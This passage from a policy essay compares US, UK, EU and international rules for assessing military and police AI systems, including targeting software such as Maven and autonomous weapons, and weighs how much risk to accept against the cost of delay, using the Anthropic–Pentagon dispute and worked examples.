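| Data | Record where the data came from, whether the source was reliable and whether the data covered real conditions |
| Testing | Test in a realistic context, with an independent evaluation "to the extent practicable" |
| People | Train and assess operators, and reduce overreliance such as automation bias |
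| Monitoring | Keep testing the system in use, and review it periodically |

The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. The required steps were close to those a careful assessor would follow anyway, and they covered the users as well as the software. But the rule set no numerical limits, and the agency that wanted the system judged whether the benefits were large enough.

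An agency's chief AI officer could also waive any of the practices for up to a year and renew the waiver. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security", or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." An impediment to operations is the easiest ground to claim during a war. The framework limited the temptation to claim one, because the officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days.

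The framework was still formally in force when US missiles hit the school in Minab in February 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon had classed Maven as high-impact or waived any of the practices for it. Agencies had to publish the number of waivers, any categories they added to the framework's lists, and oversight reports as far as secrecy allowed. But they did not have to publish their inventories of high-impact uses, which went to the national security adviser. Even a thorough assessment of Maven might not have saved the school, because the practices applied to a system as a whole and did not require anyone to check the age of each record.

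### What replaced it

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Under the new memorandum, agencies must still ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must test it rigorously.

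Reliability is defined as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This leaves a gap, because Maven arguably met that definition at Minab when it recommended a site that its data listed as military. Controllability is more useful for preventing physical harm, because it means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Monitoring outcomes properly would require an agency to find out whom its strikes had killed.

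The White House memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads responsible at every level of command, but the obligations it refers to concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The same section does not mention deaths or injuries. The memorandum mentions civilian harm only in its statement of purpose, as something that AI can help to reduce. It also defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term anywhere else in its published text.

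The new memorandum omits several parts of the 2024 framework. It has no category of high-impact uses and no list of prohibited ones. It does not require agencies to weigh benefits against risks before a particular use, or to publish how many waivers they grant. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. For physical safety, the loss of the assessment before use matters more, although the documents that the memorandum ordered could restore it.

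| Ordered document | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September |
| Classified annex | 3 September |
| Training curriculum, including the limits of current AI | 3 October |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing national security AI | 3 October |

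The governance policy matters most. It must include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is "appropriate." Those rules require testing and an impact assessment, so copying them would restore much of the 2024 framework. If the policy's drafters decide the rules are inappropriate for targeting, AI used for that purpose would still not be subject to those requirements.

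There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the updated directive, which was due three months ago. The status of the other documents is harder to judge because the annex is secret and White House officials review the strategy and the testing methods before publication.

### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's rule for weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version, and weapons remained subject to it under the 2024 framework.

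The directive requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never been clearly defined.

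The testing requirements are more precise. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for input. Before the weapon enters service, testing must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is hard to show for a learned model, which must be retrained and then tested again.

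The Department of Defense's directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean never attacking. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets." If the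 weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or types of target later change substantially, it must go through the review again.

The exemptions matter as much as the rule:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. A drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot has marked would normally count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody can correct it after jamming cuts the link.
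- Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit this description. An aircraft presumably counts as an object, although the two that Patriot shot down in 2003 had crews inside.
- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need."

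Exempt weapons must still go through testing and a legal review. There are also good reasons to exempt defensive systems. Armed forces have used them for decades, and incoming missiles leave little time to respond. But the exemption means that the most senior check need not cover the kind of autonomous weapon with the best-documented record of killing the wrong people.

The directive applies only to weapons, so the requirement to assess software such as Maven came from the 2024 framework. The directive stayed in force when Trump rescinded the framework, but the requirement ended for the kind of software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target.

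The ordered update may change what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, people disagree about what the term means, and the existing definitions need an update more than an overhaul. Even a small change in wording could affect which weapons need senior approval. If the Pentagon defined a "specific target group" more loosely, for example, a swarm sent to find any tank in a valley might count as semi-autonomous and be exempt.

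The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes helping industry and the armed forces to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs.

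### The defence bill

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law, which would make them more durable because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but only Congress can change a statute. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a set of rules in its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual legislation that sets Pentagon policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the rules largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the draft's main text.

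Under the draft, human judgement requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and must also record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. These records would address a problem Airwars encountered when US Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether a strike in Iraq had relied on Maven.

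The committee would also write the existing senior review into law and create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions. But this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough staff to carry out a legal duty to test.

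The committee is much less cautious in the rest of its language, largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong guardrails in the final bill.

The House passed its own version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December. The procurement and research parts of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a repository for test results. No section heading in those two parts matches the Senate committee's rules on human judgement or its incident repository.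 The negotiators may still have kept them, since they could be in a later part of the bill. The text becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Federal and local police

Memorandum M-25-21 is the main rule for most other federal uses of AI, including much of law enforcement. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued it in April 2025 to replace an earlier memorandum from the Biden administration. Like the 2024 framework, M-25-21 has a category of high-impact AI and uses the test of whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and forecasting crime.

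A federal police agency has to test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, train its staff, monitor the results and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to comply or stop using the system. They also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which give outsiders more information than they got under the national security framework.

The memorandum has considerable limits. It doesn't cover national security systems, so face-matching software may need an impact assessment when federal agents use it to find a fraudster but not when an intelligence agency uses it to find a spy. A chief AI officer can also grant waivers and exempt small pilot programs. Appeals are much less help to someone whom officers have already stopped at gunpoint than to someone who was wrongly denied a benefit.

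M-25-21's biggest limit is that it binds only federal agencies. It doesn't cover Baltimore County's schools and police, which installed gun-detection cameras, or Chicago, which paid for ShotSpotter. Most American policing is local, so most of the police cases that ended in injury or a drawn gun fall outside the rule.

Some states and cities have filled part of the gap. A New York City law passed in 2020 requires the police to publish a policy on the impact and use of each surveillance technology. The law is mainly about privacy and oversight, and it doesn't require the police to measure how often an alert is wrong.

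Virginia's law goes further and allows local police to use only facial recognition software that has scored at least 98% true positives in a relevant federal test. That score measures how often the software finds the right face. It is much weaker evidence of how often the software picks out the wrong one, which is the error that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest. The law also requires similar performance across demographic groups, but a laboratory test can't show whether detectives will check a match against other evidence.

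### Britain and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rule on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, so decision support systems and weapons come under the same policy. It would therefore cover a British equivalent of Maven, whereas neither of the two American rules covered Maven itself.

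JSP 936, an internal policy, requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must identify a system's ethical and safety risks, manage them from design to disposal, and seek more senior approval when the risk is higher. The ministry assesses its own projects and has no general duty to publish the results, so the quality of the assessments is as hard for outsiders to judge as it is in the US.

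The EU's AI Act is enforced through fines and outside supervision, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so if an army gives its face-matching software to the police for a criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use.

The Act treats many police systems as high-risk, including remote facial recognition and software that assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Spain's VioGén does the latter, so it is included if its statistical formula counts as AI under the Act's definition. The high-risk list doesn't mention cameras that detect guns, but it does include systems used to dispatch the emergency services or set their priorities. A gun detector that automatically sends police to a school would therefore have a good chance of qualifying, while one that only alerts a guard might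 not.

The maker of a high-risk system must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The design must let the people overseeing the system understand its limits and override it. Under the Act, they also need to be aware of automation bias. Police forces and other public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system.

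These requirements are weaker for policing. Makers of most high-risk police systems check their own compliance, although facial recognition may need an outside assessment. Police uses go into a part of the EU's register that the public can't see. The Act normally requires two people to confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police if it would be disproportionate.

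The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the Act doesn't require European police to carry out an assessment until then. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including the ban on using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

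### Legal reviews of new weapons

The oldest of these duties is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the UK, Russia and Ukraine. The US, Israel and Iran have not, but US Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

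An Article 36 review tests whether a weapon is legal, so a weapon that makes dangerous mistakes can still pass. Error rates matter because the law forbids weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target, so a drone that attacked any warm object would fail. But a drone that mistook one tractor in 500 for a tank might pass, since no treaty sets the error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate.

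Learned software also makes it harder to know when a review is out of date. Retraining a drone's image model can change what the drone attacks, whereas a rifle stays the same after it passes review. A sensible state would review the weapon again after each important change, but the article has no rule for when that is necessary.

It is also disputed whether decision support systems need a review. A database that ranks targets isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, but "means or method of warfare" is a broad phrase, and software that determines which buildings an army bombs could reasonably count as part of its method. States that take the narrow view can leave such software unreviewed. Other people might not find out, because Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to carry them out systematically.

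### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. In November 2026 the governments decided to start drafting rules. The US has generally preferred nonbinding commitments.

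The forum works by consensus, so any member can block a text. A weak text or none at all is therefore more likely than a strong one, but even a nonbinding text could give armies a common standard for testing weapons and limiting where, when and against what targets they may be used.

The talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Unless the drafters widen the subject, the rules won't cover software that recommends targets to a commander, however quickly the commander approves them.

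### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be assessed | Who checks | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework, rescinded June 2026 | US agencies using AI in national security systems | Benefits, risks, data and performance of high-impact uses | The agency, with an independent evaluator where practicable | Number of waivers; categories that agencies added; oversight reports as far as secrecy allows |
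| NSPM-11 | US defence, intelligence and other national security agencies | Reliability, security and function; details left to later documents | Agency heads | Testing methods "where appropriate" |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Human judgement, failures, risks to non-targets, legality | Testers and lawyers; three senior officials for most new autonomous weapons | The directive, but no duty to publish reviews |
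| M-25-21 | Federal agencies, outside national security systems | Impact and performance of high-impact uses | The agency's chief AI officer, with reports to OMB | Yearly inventory of uses |
| JSP 936 | UK Ministry of Defence | Ethical, legal and safety risks of all defence AI | Senior officers in the ministry | The policy, but no general duty to publish assessments |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Makers and users of AI in the EU, outside military and national security uses | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Mostly the maker, under national supervisors | Little for police, whose register entries are not public |
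| Article 36 | States that have joined Additional Protocol I | Legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare | The state itself | Nothing required |

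## How much risk is acceptable, and does delay cost lives too?

None of these rules sets a maximum rate of mistaken deaths or injuries, so officials have to decide how much risk to accept. No single level suits every use. A crew under missile attack may have to act on weak evidence because waiting could kill people, while a planned strike or arrest can usually wait for another check.

### The case for speed

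In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to adopt AI faster. His strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's current name for itself, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, though the memorandum doesn't define the term.

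Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and officials must approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war." The Navy's AI strategy repeats the sentence about alignment, according to The Decoder.

The main argument for speed is that an enemy with faster systems will kill more of one's own soldiers. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the US has to be able to respond to whatever its adversaries use in battle. Data on Ukraine's drones support the argument for speed. At the midpoints of the success-rate ranges CSIS reported, hitting 100 targets takes about 670 drones without autonomous navigation and about 130 with it. A brigade that waited a year for the software would need about five times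 as many drones during that year to hit the same number of targets. But this evidence is about navigation, while Hegseth's memorandum covers everything from office work to "kill chain execution."

People also kill by mistake, as in the 2021 Kabul strike. If software would prevent some of these deaths, every month of delay leads to more deaths. The memorandum's public text doesn't make this argument or mention harm to civilians, though Trump's June memorandum does.

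Finally, real use reveals faults that tests miss. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands and gather feedback "within days not years." Maven's suppliers learned from Ukraine that their models needed retraining. Learning from use works best when users can see the mistakes, which is often hard after a strike.

### The case for assurance first

Nobody can reverse a mistaken strike, and every copy of a faulty model can repeat the mistake. Early accidents can also lead an army to stop using a good system, as happened after the Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

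Efforts to deliver weapons faster can also remove the checks that catch errors. Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, partly because rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and drop most of its contractors because he thought the office slowed weapons delivery.

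*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports former defence officials' views on cuts to the Defense Department's testing office. Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, suggested that the motive was to field new weapons quickly: "No testers, no failures." William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, said a weapon's builders may not tell you whether they tested it properly. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office but called it "burdensome" and thought some cuts might make sense.

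*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the cuts had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

The 30-day target makes this harder. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 3,000 independent cases without an error to show that an error rate is probably below 0.1%. That is 100 cases a day for a month, and testers must start again with the next model. Software alone could process the cases in an hour, but testing it together with its users takes much longer.

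In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker standards for acceptable risk, and that they replace measurable limits with vague promises, such as a promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe." They also warn that rushed systems give enemies more weaknesses to exploit, so the side that lowers its standards could end up weaker.

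One model for setting risk limits comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. During the Cold War, he proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a much lower design target. This example shows that a country in an arms race can keep strict limits for its power stations. It is weaker evidence about weapons in battle, where holding back can also kill people.

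### When is waiting worth it?

Suppose an army's current methods kill ten civilians a month by mistake. New software would cut that to six if it works, but a hidden fault would raise it to 40. Three months of testing would find the fault.

If the software is sound, waiting loses 12 lives (3 × 4). If it is faulty and nobody in the field would notice for three months, waiting saves 90 lives (3 × 30). The army should therefore wait if the chance of a fault is above about 12% (12 ÷ 102). But if users would notice the fault and stop using the software within two weeks, waiting saves only about 15 lives, and the break-even point rises to 44% (12 ÷ 27).

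Much of the disagreement about how fast to adopt AI is therefore about how quickly errors can be found. Software that steers drones is better suited to early use than software that names suspected fighters, because errors in naming people may go unnoticed for years. An army can also find some faults without hurting anyone by running new software alongside its existing process and not acting on the outputs.

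### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument over reliability became a legal dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." The company did not oppose such weapons in principle, and Amodei said they might prove critical to national defence. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer to work together on making the systems more reliable. The statement did not include an error rate.

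The government's objection was mainly about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that the people who set the terms of war should be accountable to the public, and that a company is not.

A vendor's limits could also be dangerous in an emergency. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado would have had no time to call.

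Both sides could be right, because a model may be too unreliable for autonomous weapons even if the government is the proper body to make that judgement. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account that the government did not dispute. How much a vendor's ban improves safety depends largely on how well the Pentagon tests its own weapons. If its tests are thorough, the ban adds little protection and may be a hindrance. If they are poor, the vendor's knowledge of how its model fails is a useful extra safeguard, though only until the Pentagon buys from someone else.

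After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, rejected one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. The judge found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

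On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

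Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The Pentagon has reason to exclude an unpredictable model, but also reason not to let it choose targets. The same concern applies to competing models.

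### Three yardsticks

An agency could require a system to be as safe as trained people doing the same task. It could require the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. Or it could set the same maximum risk for every system.

The three can give different answers for the same system. In this invented example, trained staff can plan 1,000 strikes without the software and 3,000 with it. An extra check compares each target with recent images. The ceiling is two wrong strikes per 1,000.

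| | Staff alone | With software | With software and image check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong strikes per 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong strikes in total | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| As safe as trained people, per strike? | – | Yes | Yes |
| As low as reasonably practicable? | No | No | Yes, if no other cheap check remains |
| Under the ceiling? | No | No | Yes |

Comparison with people is the only one of the three that directly counts the harm people already do. But the software in the middle column passes even though the number of wrong strikes more than doubles, so an assessor should compare total harm as well as the rate. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but ignoring human error would hide the harm that delay causes.

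A system without the image check fails the "reasonably practicable" test. At half an hour per target, the check takes 1,500 hours and prevents nine wrong strikes, or about 167 hours for each strike prevented. Few people would call that too much time. But the test sets no upper limit on risk, so a system could pass while still killing many people if no reasonably practicable safeguards were left to add.

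A ceiling is the hardest of the three to argue away under pressure. Engineers often express one as a safety integrity level. The lowest level allows a safeguard to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. Reviewers who miss ten of 50 planted errors fail 20% of the time, so they don't meet even the lowest level. But if a ceiling blocks the software in the middle column and staff carry out the same 3,000 strikes without it, they hit 15 wrong targets instead of 12.

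Combining the three standards is better than choosing one. A system would have to cause no more total harm than the people it replaces, include every affordable safeguard, and stay under a limit on risk that also applies to staff working without AI. British safety regulators already combine a risk limit with the "reasonably practicable" test for industrial risks.

### Who bears the risk, and who accepts it?

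The official who formally accepts the residual risk is rarely one of the people it could kill. Soldiers bear some of it, but they gain most from faster systems, and they have commanders and voters at home to speak for them. Civilians in a foreign country bear risk without a vote or much chance of compensation. In 1969 Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. By that standard, the limit for foreign civilians should be much stricter than the limit for troops.

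Khlaaf and Myers West want societies to set the limits through democratic debate. That would be better than a memorandum from one official, but American voters could still choose a limit that protects American soldiers at the expense of Iranian or Somali families. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. If he is right, a system that makes each strike safer could still lead to more civilian deaths.

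Suspects also have no say before police act on an alert. In a democracy they can vote or sue afterwards, as the Aurora settlement shows, but a lawsuit cannot help someone who has died.

### A missile attack and a planned strike

How sure a person should be before using force depends on the cost of waiting. Let q be the probability that the target is a real threat, L the expected deaths from holding off if it is, and F the expected deaths from acting if it isn't. Counting all lives equally, acting costs fewer lives if q·L is greater than (1 − q)·F, which means:

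q > F / (F + L)

The figures below are illustrative.

| Decision | L | F | Minimum q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at a possible missile that may be a two-seat jet | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Fire at a possible missile that may be an airliner | 20 | 290 | 94% |
| Bomb a suspected arms depot now, not tomorrow | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |
| Raid a suspect's home with guns drawn now, not tomorrow | 0.001 | 0.02 | 95% |

A missile attack on a base can therefore justify firing on evidence that would be far too weak for a planned strike. In the last two rows, waiting does little harm because the building or the suspect will probably still be there tomorrow, and a day is long enough to check a record or watch a house. If the suspect is about to shoot a hostage, L is much higher and the police may have to act at once.

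The formula ignores bystanders who die when the target is correct, and the law doesn't let a commander trade lives freely. Under Additional Protocol I, for instance, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one. A commander can also create false urgency by choosing the pace of strikes. The building in Minab that was supposedly an arms depot had stood there for years, and no public evidence shows that it had to be hit on the first day.

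Even a real emergency does not justify having skipped tests before it began. The Patriot crews had little time in 2003, but the Army had already had years to fix the software.
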